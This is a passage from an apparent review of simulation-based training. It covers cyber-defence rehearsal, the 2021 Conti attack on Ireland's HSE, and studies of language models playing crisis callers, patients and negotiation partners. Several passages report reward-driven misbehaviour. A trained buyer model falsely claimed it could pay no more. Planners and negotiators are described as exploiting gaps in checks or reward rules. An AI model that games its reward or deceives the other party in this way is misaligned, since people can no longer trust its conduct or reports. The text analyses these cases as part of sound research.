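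The results from the novice attack raise a further doubt about the checks. Even after the replay, the model missed 40% of the attacker's actions on average, yet 90% of the recoveries counted as complete. It may be possible to repair the servers without knowing exactly how the intruder got in, or some recoveries may have left the attacker a way back in that the checks did not cover. In the second case, a planner that searches for the fastest plan to pass the checks would tend to leave that gap open.

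The simulated intruder also doesn't respond to the defender, so the model leaves out the risk of alerting an intruder. In the planning model for the 33-component network, a safe machine stays safe for as long as the repairs take. In the five-server version, the attack can spread, but only at fixed probabilities.

### Attackers and defenders that train each other

Self-play replaces the scripted attack with a second AI system, which learns to attack the network while the first learns to defend it. Saghir explains why this is attractive in a 2026 blog post, *The verification asymmetry*. An attacker proves that a weakness exists by exploiting it once, but a night with no sign of an attack doesn't show that a defender was right to report "all clear".

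In self-play, the attacker records its own actions, so the trainer can tell a night without an attack from a night with a hidden intruder. The trainer can then reward the defender for each intrusion it finds and penalise it for each false alarm. Practice material is plentiful, and the attacks get harder as the defender improves. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero became very strong in a similar way.

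However, the defender practises only against attacks its training partner can produce. Suppose the partner's methods cover 70% of the attacks a hospital will face, and the defender stops 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. It scores 90% in training but would stop only 69% of attacks at the hospital (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Nobody can calculate the hospital figure in advance, because the share of future attacks that the partner covers is unknown.

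Saghir says a partner would probably have missed attacks such as SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used software, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging component. He adds that networks change after training ends, and that somebody still has to decide how much credit a defender deserves for finding an intruder six months late.

Supporters of self-play can reply that a response often works against attacks the defender has never seen. For example, isolating a server cuts off an intruder who came in through a poisoned update just as well as one who guessed a password. Many damaging attacks also use familiar methods. Saghir argues that self-play can make a defence measurably better but can't prove it complete, which seems right, though he offers no experiment. We don't yet know how much self-play improves a defender's performance against real intruders.

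### The attack on Ireland's health service

On 14 May 2021, criminals set off Conti ransomware in the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the attackers had used relatively well-known techniques. A good simulated attacker could probably have produced most of this attack in a rehearsal.

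Detecting the attack was not the main difficulty either. The attackers had been inside for eight weeks, since somebody opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 10 May, one hospital found suspicious activity on an important server. On 12 May, another warned the HSE's technology office, and the next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE did not open an investigation. The hospital that had sent the warning and the Department of Health each blocked an attack on their own networks on 13 May.

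By ten to three on the morning of the attack, hospitals were reporting encrypted systems. The HSE switched off all its computer systems and cut the national health network off from the internet. This locked the attackers out, but it also took away email, networked telephones, patient records and laboratory systems. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Turning the systems back on later could not make up for the weeks of treatment patients had missed.

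A digital twin might have shown which clinical services would fail when particular servers went down. But the HSE had more than 4,500 servers and over 1,000 applications, compared with 33 components in the larger of the two digital-twin experiments. PwC also had to recommend that the HSE draw up an initial register of its equipment, which it would have needed before anyone could copy its network.

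A much cheaper rehearsal, such as an afternoon spent talking through a pretend attack, would probably have exposed other gaps. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most urgent ones. The Stack, a technology news site, reported, citing the review, that the HSE also had no written instructions for responding to a cyber incident. Its only documented recovery plans for a large ransomware attack covered Active Directory, the system that manages user accounts.

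The HSE and the government announced on the first day that they would not pay a ransom. Six days later, the attackers posted a link to a working decryption key anyway. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC thought it highly likely that without the key the HSE would have lost significant data and taken considerably longer to recover. Even with the key, decrypting all the servers took until 21 September.

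The free key was one of several pieces of luck. The attackers did not destroy data on a large scale or target medical devices, and the ransomware did not reach the cloud system that handled COVID-19 vaccinations. Refusing to pay may well have been right, since payment encourages more attacks and does not guarantee a working key. But the government could not count on getting a key for free.

Simple measures of the response can mislead too. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70. Detection was faster than average only because the attackers revealed themselves by encrypting the files. If they had waited until the autumn, the HSE might have been slower than average at both.

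Several of the most important decisions were about law, patient care and staffing, and had little to do with the network. The HSE obtained a High Court order against anyone sharing the stolen data, and gave legal cover to doctors, nurses and midwives, many of whom were working without their usual records. Some cancer patients were halfway through radiotherapy when their treatment plans became inaccessible. They needed new scans to continue safely, so some hospitals arranged for the scans to be done at nearby private clinics. Managers also had to introduce rotas when they saw that the people running the response were close to burning out.

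A copy of the HSE's network would not have included a judge, a cancer patient or an exhausted technician. Before the attack, the HSE had planned for storms, pandemics and terrorism, but always on the assumption that its computers would keep working. PwC advises other organisations to practise for a ransomware attack that disables every system, including the usual means of communication, and takes weeks or months to recover from. That kind of rehearsal needs people to play the minister, the judge and the extortionist.

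## How closely do language models imitate people in a crisis or a negotiation?

Rehearsing a conversation with an extortionist, or with the man behind the bedroom door, requires someone or something to play him. A language model in that role is called a simulated counterpart. It can play the same scene a thousand times, far more than an actor would, but practice with it teaches the right lesson only if the model reacts to each sentence roughly as a real person would.

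### Building the other party

The simplest way to simulate the other person is a role-play prompt, a few lines telling the model that it is an angry, frightened man with a handgun and that a police negotiator is on the phone. The developer controls the situation and can change it in a minute, but the model's default tendencies determine everything else, including how fast the man calms down and what calms him.

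A more detailed prompt adds a persona with hidden facts. For example, the man lost his job on Friday and his gun is not loaded. The model may mention the job only after the negotiator has shown that she is listening, and may reveal that the gun is unloaded only once the man trusts her. A grader can then check whether she learned both facts. The weakness is that the model playing the man also decides when she has met these conditions.

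A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, by having it predict what the caller said next in real transcripts. This replaces some of the model's habits with the way people in trouble write and speak. However, the transcripts are usually confidential, and the model drifts towards the most common phrases. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, measured this drift using up to 160,000 sessions from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. In a real user's session, 96.5% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 86.7% in sessions with the model fine-tuned on the most data.

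Adversarial training can repair some of this. DIAL adds a detector, a second network that estimates after each message the probability *p* that the user is real. A message's score is the change it causes in the log-odds:

score = ln(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − ln(p_before / (1 − p_before))

A message that lowers the estimate from 50% to 20% scores ln(0.25) − ln(1), or about −1.39. The trainer takes the two lowest-scoring messages in a conversation, generates eight alternatives to each, and trains the simulator to prefer a convincing alternative to an unconvincing one. It then trains a new detector on the improved simulator and repeats the process.

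After three rounds, the share of distinct sequences had risen to 94.8%. Team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side picked out the real one in 55% of 100 pairs, down from 67% before adversarial training. With samples this small, chance could account for part of the drop. The detector still did better with more text, and its correlation with the truth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.06 on the first turn to 0.34 on the tenth.

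Zhu and colleagues also compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation between the two error rates was 0.53 after fine-tuning alone and 0.82 after two adversarial rounds. With only 14 chatbots, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. This test is still more useful than checking whether simulated users can fool a reader, because a trainer needs a simulator that ranks good and bad conduct correctly.

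Li, Liu and Huang (2025), in *VicSim*, trained a simulated victim who reports incidents to a dispatcher by text message. They fine-tuned the simulator on chat logs from a system that American colleges use, and listed the key facts of each incident in its prompt so that it would not invent others. They also trained it against a detector, which they first taught to recognise emotions and grammatical mistakes because a detector can only penalise what it can recognise. Human raters found the simulator more human-like than GPT-4. Neither the fine-tuning nor the training against the detector specifies what the victim wants or believes, so the developer cannot decide in advance what will win the victim's trust.

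A hybrid system uses explicit rules to decide how the simulated person reacts. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to Lilobot, a program that plays a bullied child for trainee counsellors at a Dutch helpline. Lilobot keeps a list of the child's beliefs and goals. If the counsellor asks how the bullying makes the child feel, the language model matches the question to a known type, and the rules strengthen the child's belief that the counsellor can be trusted. The beliefs determine the child's current goal and the kind of reply, and the language model then writes the reply, guided by four examples. If the counsellor skips a stage of the conversation, such as building rapport, the child may leave.

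The developer can inspect and adjust every step between a sentence and its effect on the simulated child's trust. But somebody has to write the rules, so the child's trust grows the way the writer believes trust grows. When a message matches no known type, the language model generates a reply without those rules. In a test with 37 people, 26 preferred the hybrid to the older version with canned replies. The participants rated the human-likeness of its behaviour at 0.79 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.35 for the older version. They did not have to be counsellors, and nobody compared the program with real children.

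### The same tasks with 451 people

The largest direct comparison of simulated and human users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from an airline or shop customer, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer instead, in three separate groups that each covered all the tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

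They summarised the result in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these cover behaviour, and each is built up from simple counts, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks". If the count is M for the simulator and H for people, the match is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the match is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether the simulator and people rate the agent similarly in a questionnaire afterwards.

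DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. People scored 92.7, which measures how closely the three human groups resembled one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style (length, politeness, repetition) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Frustration, accusation, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
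| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |

Style accounts for about two fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and ratings account for almost another quarter. Too many polite phrases may matter less than the other differences when training a negotiator, so a simulator's total score is a poor guide to whether it suits that job.

In the conversations, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. A person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, could not identify the order, and took eight turns, while GPT-4o gave the agent everything it needed in full sentences and finished in three. When the agent brought up the wrong flight booking, a person answered "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway.

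*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when 146 people and simulated users planned trips, meals, lessons and gifts with an AI assistant. Except when planning gifts, people mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once.

Customers who explain everything and forgive mistakes make the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower.

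More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The index clearly rose with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.1, a much newer model. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Asking for realism did not help either. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, but the result suggests that a developer who uses instructions to correct one habit can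 easily make another worse.

The counts are also crude because they include angry words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator could therefore match people's average anger but express it at the wrong moments. A negotiator who practiced with such a simulator would learn the wrong lesson, because its outbursts would have nothing to do with what she said.

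### Simulated people in a crisis

The customer-service figures may not carry over to a barricade, where someone may be deciding whether to fire a gun. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, tense encounters between police and civilians. They collected about 5,000 videos from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, kept 1,500 encounters averaging 18 minutes each, and fine-tuned five small language models on the transcripts to play the civilian.

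Before this training, the language model Qwen 2.5 answered an officer's order to stop resisting with "Please calm down. I am not resisting." Afterwards it shouted at him to let go and demanded to know why he was grabbing it. Two other language models scored realism from 0 to 100. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave Qwen 35.4 before the training and 62.1 after it. It gave 55.4 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general model that had seen a few examples in its prompt. A police instructor and a crisis intervention specialist, who did not know which model was which, gave the fine-tuned Qwen 4.28 out of 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.90. The two other models they rated, neither of them fine-tuned, both scored below 2.31.

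This is good evidence that real transcripts improve how a simulated civilian sounds, but weaker evidence about how he reacts. In the main test, the model answered an officer's recorded lines in turn, and those lines did not change in response to its answers. The experts rated only models, so nobody knows what score a real civilian would have received. People also tend to post videos of dramatic encounters, and the researchers then filtered for tension, so a model trained on these transcripts may be too ready to shout. Hasan and colleagues say they have not validated the models for training officers.

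Crisis line transcripts let researchers compare models with people over a whole conversation. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the emotion in each message of 2,478 conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service where volunteers answer text messages. All the conversations were about grief, and all the texters had identified themselves as Black. The researchers then had three leading models write similar conversations, with either one model writing both sides or two models writing one side each.

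A real texter who expressed a negative emotion did so again in the next message 84.1% of the time, and a simulated one 89.4% of the time. If these rates stayed constant, a run of negative messages would average about six for a real texter (1 / 0.159) and more than nine for a simulated one (1 / 0.106). Real texters moved directly from a negative to a positive emotion 14.9% of the time, and simulated ones 10.3% of the time. Despair followed by a moment of hope was common in the real conversations, often long before the conversation ended.

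The real conversations also varied more. They divided almost evenly among five patterns, including early relief, late relief and distress that never lifted, with 19% to 22% in each. When one model wrote both sides, distress started high and fell steadily in 34% of the conversations, compared with 19% of the real ones. When two models talked to each other, 64% of the conversations ended in unrelieved distress, partly because of the rule for ending them.

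Simulated people in a crisis can be too easy to help or too hard. Without fine-tuning, the simulated users of Ash were too compliant and cheerful, while many of the simulated texters were too stuck. How the developer sets up the conversation seems to matter as much as the model, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The labels are uncertain because they came from a small model that sometimes misread African American English, in one case taking a message about loneliness as hopeful. The synthetic conversations also could not take their topics from the original conversations, which were confidential.

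### What the transcripts leave out

A chat model replies whenever the other side has finished, so a developer who wants silence has to program it. In a real crisis, a barricaded man may stop answering for twenty minutes, and the negotiator has to decide whether to speak without knowing if he is asleep, listening, or hurt. In the Lilobot test, the simulated child took 15 to 25 seconds to reply because the server was slow. Participants complained, and although a real child might take as long, a trainee can't learn anything from a delay caused by the server.

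A model can easily imitate the misspellings and slurred words of someone who is drunk or on drugs, but an intoxicated person also forgets what he agreed to ten minutes ago and misjudges what he hears. The model can read the whole conversation and would have to act as if it could not. None of these experiments measured whether a model can do that consistently.

To play someone who is lying, a model must keep what is true separate from what the person claims, and let the difference show only in small slips. Simulators that volunteer their order number in the first message are unlikely to do this well by default. Haggling is easier to control because code can enforce a limit, as it did for the simulated seller's secret cost in the price negotiations described earlier. There is no comparable check for whether a simulated man's lie about a second hostage is believable.

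People also change their minds abruptly. Wang and colleagues summarise research on simple games, which found that models trusted and cooperated more than people did. The models also relied heavily on the most recent events and lacked people's tendency to change course after a surprise. For example, the man may abandon his surrender when he hears a siren, and a trainee who has practised only with men who soften steadily will not expect it.

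Violence is the hardest behaviour to simulate accurately because so little data exists. A simulated man fires his gun when the model writes that he does or when a programmed rule triggers it, and somebody has to choose how likely each provocation is to make him fire. A police service that saw one barricade a year end in injury would have ten cases after a decade, too few to show which things said to the person raise the risk. The transcripts of police encounters record what people said but not how they sounded or moved, so they may not show a hand moving towards a pocket.

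### Can a safety-trained model play a dangerous man?

Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite and to refuse to threaten or manipulate people. A model asked to play an armed hostage-taker may therefore refuse, make him too gentle and willing to discuss his feelings, or play a stock villain who shouts but doesn't try to manipulate anyone. In the last two cases the exercise continues, and participants may not notice that the character is unrealistic.

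*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play fictional characters ranging from saints to villains. The less moral the character, the less convincing the portrayal. Models did worst with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulation, often substituting plain aggression. This is the most direct evidence that safety training interferes with imitation. But villains may also be harder to write, and comparing characters or different companies' models cannot fully separate the two explanations.

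Hasan and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the poor results of Falcon 3, which gained the least realism from fine-tuning (18.5 points, by Gemini's scores). They think its alignment training may have made the new examples less effective, but they did not test this. Their results make it doubtful, because Granite 3.0, which they describe as "safety aligned", gained the most, at 28.1 points.

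A cleaner experiment, which nobody has yet done, would give the same dangerous roles to one model before and after safety training and have negotiators judge both versions without knowing which was which. Training for helpfulness in general may be partly responsible, since the simulated airline customers were also too obliging even though their roles involved nothing dangerous. If helpfulness is the main cause, removing a model's refusals would produce a hostage-taker who makes threats but still cooperates.

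### Human role-players

Supporters of simulated counterparts reply that human role-play, the usual alternative, is also an imitation. At the Dutch helpline, one counsellor plays the child while another practises. Each exercise therefore takes a second person's time, and the helpline trained more than 340 volunteers in 2023. In the customer-service study, one of the researchers checked 51 of the human conversations and found that 11 failed because of poor role-play or careless answers to the questionnaire. The study removed conversations that an automatic check rejected, so its human score of 92.7 describes acceptable role-players. Real customers, with their own money at stake, might be less patient.

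In 2013, Elizabeth Stokoe, who studies recorded conversation, compared real police interviews of suspects with training interviews in which an actor played the suspect. Officers in training made many of the same moves as officers in real interviews, but more elaborately and explicitly, apparently so that assessors would see them. Replacing the actor with a language model would not remove this problem, because trainees would still know they were in an exercise.

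Role-play can reveal skill even when it is imperfect. In 2005, Vincent Van Hasselt and colleagues built a test for crisis negotiators from real incidents, with someone playing the person in crisis. Experienced negotiators did better than people without that experience. A simulated counterpart that doesn't pass for human could meet the same standard if skilled negotiators got better results from it than unskilled ones. That would show that it responds to skill in general, though perhaps not to the details a trainee most needs to learn.

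Some of those details are very small. Rein Sikveland and Stokoe studied recordings of British police negotiating with people who were threatening suicide, and reported in 2020 that offers to "talk" met more resistance than offers to "speak". An actor has no reason to know this, and a language model might not reproduce it. A developer could test whether a model does in an afternoon, by starting the same simulated conversation a few hundred times with each word and counting the refusals. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

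## Does practice against simulated people improve conduct with real ones?

The direct way to test whether practice against a simulated person helps is to let trainees practise and then observe them with real people. Ratings of the simulation's realism can't settle the question, because a negotiator might learn from an unconvincing simulation of a man with a handgun or pick up bad habits from a perfectly realistic one. Researchers have run this test with both AI systems and human trainees, though mostly in much calmer conversations than those in a barricade.

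### Changing only the practice partner

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users. They kept the training algorithm and model graders the same, so any difference between the trained assistants should come from the simulated user.

One simulated user was a general language model prompted to play a user with a given goal and not to give too much detail. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Each practice conversation lasted at most five exchanges, and two language models then scored it from 0 to 10. These graders were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer.

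The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. After each message, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants, chose the better one and continued from there. They preferred the assistant trained against the role-playing model to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned user in 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and in 57% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the role-playing model.

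Suh and colleagues explain the difference by treating the user as the assistant's environment, in which each user reaction determines the situation the assistant faces next. A role-playing model reacts politely and predictably, so the assistant practises in a narrow range of situations. Real users leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and lose patience, and the fine-tuned simulated user had learned some of these habits from them.

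The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not practised with. One of these was a second fine-tuned user, which they had trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The graders' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Assistant | With the role-player | With the fine-tuned user | With the second fine-tuned user | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
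|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained against the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 51% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58% |

A developer who tested only with the role-player would find the two assistants equally good, each 20 points better than before training. Testing with a different simulated user reveals a gap of almost 10 points between them and takes only computer time. But this test still overstated the value of practice with the role-player. With the second fine-tuned user, the assistant that had practiced this way scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement that people did not notice. The same kind of model grader also supplied the reward during training, so the assistant may have partly learned to write what such graders score highly. Testing across simulators can show that a practice partner was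 too narrow, but it is weak evidence that people will be better off.

The study with people tested only the plainest role-play prompt. On WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations, graders preferred the assistant trained with that prompt to the untrained one 55% of the time. This rose to 60% when each practice conversation began with a real person's first message, and to 61% when the role-player was also given a persona, such as an impatient user. With the fine-tuned user, it was 68%, though WildBench probably favours that user somewhat because both come from WildChat. Using a larger model as the role-player did not clearly help, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the figure to 75%.

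A police service that can't release whole transcripts might therefore improve a simulated caller by supplying the first lines of real calls. However, these results come from writing tasks. The fine-tuned simulated user gave no clear advantage in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

### Psychiatric interviews

Psychiatric intake interviews are closer to protective work because the interviewer has to find out things a patient may want to hide, including plans for suicide. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model to conduct these interviews by text.

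The researchers generated 48,243 patient cases with a language model, and a second model played the patients. A program tracked each patient's mood and candour. After every message from the interviewer, one call to the model updated both, and another wrote the reply. The patient withheld important facts until the interviewer had built rapport or asked the right question. At the end, the interviewer submitted a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A model grader scored the conversation and these documents against a rubric, with large penalties for safety failures, and the training algorithm compared several attempts at each case. Clinicians did not check the training cases individually.

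In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases. The same psychiatrist played a case once with the trained model and once with the untrained one, without knowing which was which. Both models had the same instructions. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 87%).

The panel rated the trained model's list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained model. The psychiatrists playing patients reported that the trained model followed 82% of the items on a checklist of good communication, compared with 65% for the untrained one. The trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 47% of interviews, up from 27%. But its average mark for clinical skill was only 3.04 out of 5, up from 2.32, where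 3 is satisfactory. The study did not compare either model with human interviewers.

The result shows that training against simulated people can improve a model's conduct with human role-players. It also complicates the findings of Suh and colleagues, because this simulated patient was also a prompted role-player, not fine-tuned on real patients. Perhaps the patient's changing moods and the variety of cases gave the model a range of experience that a plain prompt would not. The untrained model was also easy to improve on, since it typically ended an interview after sending only eight messages.

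A third, less encouraging explanation is that the psychiatrists followed the same disclosure rules as the simulator, deciding after each message whether the interviewer had earned the next fact. The test replaced the simulated patient with a person but kept the assumption that rapport leads to disclosure. No real patient took part at any stage, and one might tell a clumsy interviewer everything or refuse to confide in a skilled one. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that psychiatrists may act out textbook versions of symptoms.

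The trained model sent a median of 60 messages in these interviews. The actors completed them, but someone in distress might not finish one. The longer interviews might also have helped the psychiatrists guess which model they were talking to, although cases where the lengths differed more did not show clearly larger gains in the panel's scores.

### What the simulated patients got wrong

Schmidgall and colleagues replaced the human graders and then the human patients on the same 60 cases, which shows how much each replacement changed the measured benefit of training. The standardised gain in this table is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements across cases:

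| Patient | Grader | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |

The model grader preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs, and the panel preferred it in 46. A grader that scores more consistently will show a larger standardised gain even if the average improvement is the same, so the first two rows don't prove that the model grader exaggerated. The effect of replacing the patients is clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model grader's scores rose by an average of 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21, more than a third less, when psychiatrists played the patients. The two settings also used different chat interfaces, which may explain some of the difference.

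Simulation was even less informative about individual cases. The correlation between a case's gain with a simulated patient and its gain with a psychiatrist was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A developer who used the simulated results to decide which kinds of patient the trained model could safely interview would do little better than guessing. The correlation is weak partly because each psychiatrist played a case only once with each model, and a single conversation can go unusually well or badly by chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.40, and even a correlation of 0.40 would leave most of the variation unexplained.

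No human role-player checked the result that is most important for protective work. The researchers wrote 256 adversarial cases in which simulated patients hid a crisis behind an ordinary complaint, invented symptoms, put pressure on the interviewer or refused care. The untrained model failed to escalate an acute risk in 78 of these cases (30.5%), and the trained model in 33 (12.9%). Missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%, and unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8%.

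Those improvements are large, but language models played the patients and did the grading. That combination gave the largest gain on the ordinary cases, so the true reduction may be smaller. None of the three rates counts unnecessary escalation, so they can't show whether the model became better at recognising danger or just more willing to send people to hospital.

The remaining 33 failures would also be hard to catch afterwards because they are omissions. A filter can block a dangerous prescription in the text, but not a missing question about whether the patient has a gun at home. The researchers propose a checklist that keeps the interview from ending until the model has asked certain questions, and a clinician would review the result. The trained model still missed at least one important question in 61% of the ordinary simulated interviews.

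### Learning to haggle

Code can score the result of a price negotiation, so a model grader isn't needed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described at the start, the reward was the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Sometimes the seller's cost was higher than the budget, so any deal was a bad one. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $60, for example, a purchase at $60 earns (50 − 60) / |50 − 60| = −1. Walking away earns 0, so the buyer learns to refuse such deals.

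The seller was a language model with no money at stake, so it might have agreed to sell at a loss if code had not intercepted offers below its cost. A buyer in training would have learned which phrases made the seller do this and used them constantly. The researchers also removed the buyer's private reasoning from each message before the seller saw it.

The buyer's average reward on 128 products it had not seen in training rose from 0.01 to 0.77. The best of the other models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.40. The trained buyer reached a deal in 92% of negotiations, up from 73%, and on completed deals its share of the possible saving rose from 24% to 84%.

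Early in training, the buyer learned to open with such low offers that sellers walked away, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell until the buyer learned to concede. This did no harm in a simulation, but a police service could not let a negotiator go through such a stage with real people.

In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $30 and claimed it could go no higher, and the seller accepted. The claim was false, but the reward depended only on the price. At a barricade, the man could stop trusting a negotiator as soon as he caught her in a lie like this.

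The skill carried over only partly to other sellers. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.41, still more than twice that of the next best buyer, but the trained buyer reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations. With a seller told to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer's reward was 0.12. None of the sellers in these main tests was human, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to bargain with other models. We don't know whether people would accept the same prices or walk away from a $10 opening offer.

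Another experiment shows that changing the opponent can reveal a misleading gain. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two GPT models and tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with unusually large updates, improved its average score across the two test buyers, but the average hid that most of the gain came from the GPT buyer. The seller had also started to leak fragments of its machine-readable offers into 92% of its messages. Because they tested only one buyer from each company, Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or just suited this one.

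Practice at one kind of negotiation may not help with another. Hua, Huang and colleagues (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, 2026) trained a small model in six settings, including dividing items, bargaining over a price and arranging a meeting. Training in one setting improved performance in others with a similar structure, and broad practice over several issues helped in almost all of them. Training in a setting unlike the rest did not improve performance in the others. A barricade might well be such a setting, since there is no price to agree on and there are no items to divide.

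### Scoring a price and scoring a surrender

A developer could give a reward of 1 whenever the simulated man gives himself up, but this would reveal less about the negotiator's skill than the price does in the haggling game. There, the researchers chose the seller's cost, so they knew the best price any buyer could get and could measure how close each deal came. Nobody knows what it would have taken to persuade a real man to come out, or how soon he might have done so. A surrender after six hours could result from excellent negotiation or from a conversation that kept him inside five hours longer than necessary.

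This simulation also lacks the check that protected the haggling game, where code could compare an offer with the seller's cost and reject an invented concession. A language model playing an armed man gives up nothing by writing that he is putting down his gun, and a cooperative model may write it too easily. To reject an unearned surrender, the developer needs a rule for what earns one, such as a hidden trust score that must reach 70. The negotiator being trained then learns whatever raises that score. If the rule doesn't match what leads real people to surrender, the negotiator learns the wrong lesson, even though the code enforces the rule perfectly.

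The consequences of failure also differ. The buyer could walk away with a reward of 0, so it was reasonable to risk losing some deals to get better prices on the rest. A negotiator has no neutral way to leave the conversation. A developer would have to decide how many hours of waiting equal a given risk of injury, and training would teach the model to exploit any mistake in that figure.

Some parts of the conversation are easier to score. Code or a careful grader can check whether the negotiator learned that the gun was unloaded, or whether she promised something the police cannot deliver. These checks reward gathering information and being honest, which probably help, but they don't measure whether she made the man more likely to come out.

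### Counsellors who practised with simulated patients

People also learn from simulated counterparts, and they can be misled in the same way. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to two groups. Both groups chatted with a simulated patient for 20 minutes, but one could also see feedback from a second model on the strengths and weaknesses of each message, along with suggested alternatives. Everyone had a 10-minute conversation with a different simulated patient before the practice and another afterwards.

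The group with feedback improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. The group without feedback did not improve at either skill, and its empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations. The difference in empathy between the two groups was 0.72 standard deviations in favor of the group with feedback.

Louie and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients caused the decline. These patients reacted sceptically to advice, and counsellors who practised without feedback learned to give unsuitable advice less often. But the patients responded similarly to warm and cold messages, so the counsellors gradually stopped trying to be warm. Like the assistant that practised with a role-player, they learned what their partner reacted to. Without feedback, they had no way of knowing that a real patient might care about something the simulated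 patients ignored.

The study had no group without practice, so it can't show how much the simulation helped overall. It also measured skill only with simulated patients, using language models to label the counsellors' messages, and the labels were imperfect, especially for reflections. The study is good evidence that feedback matters, but it doesn't show whether any of the counsellors became better with real patients.

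### Emergency call-takers

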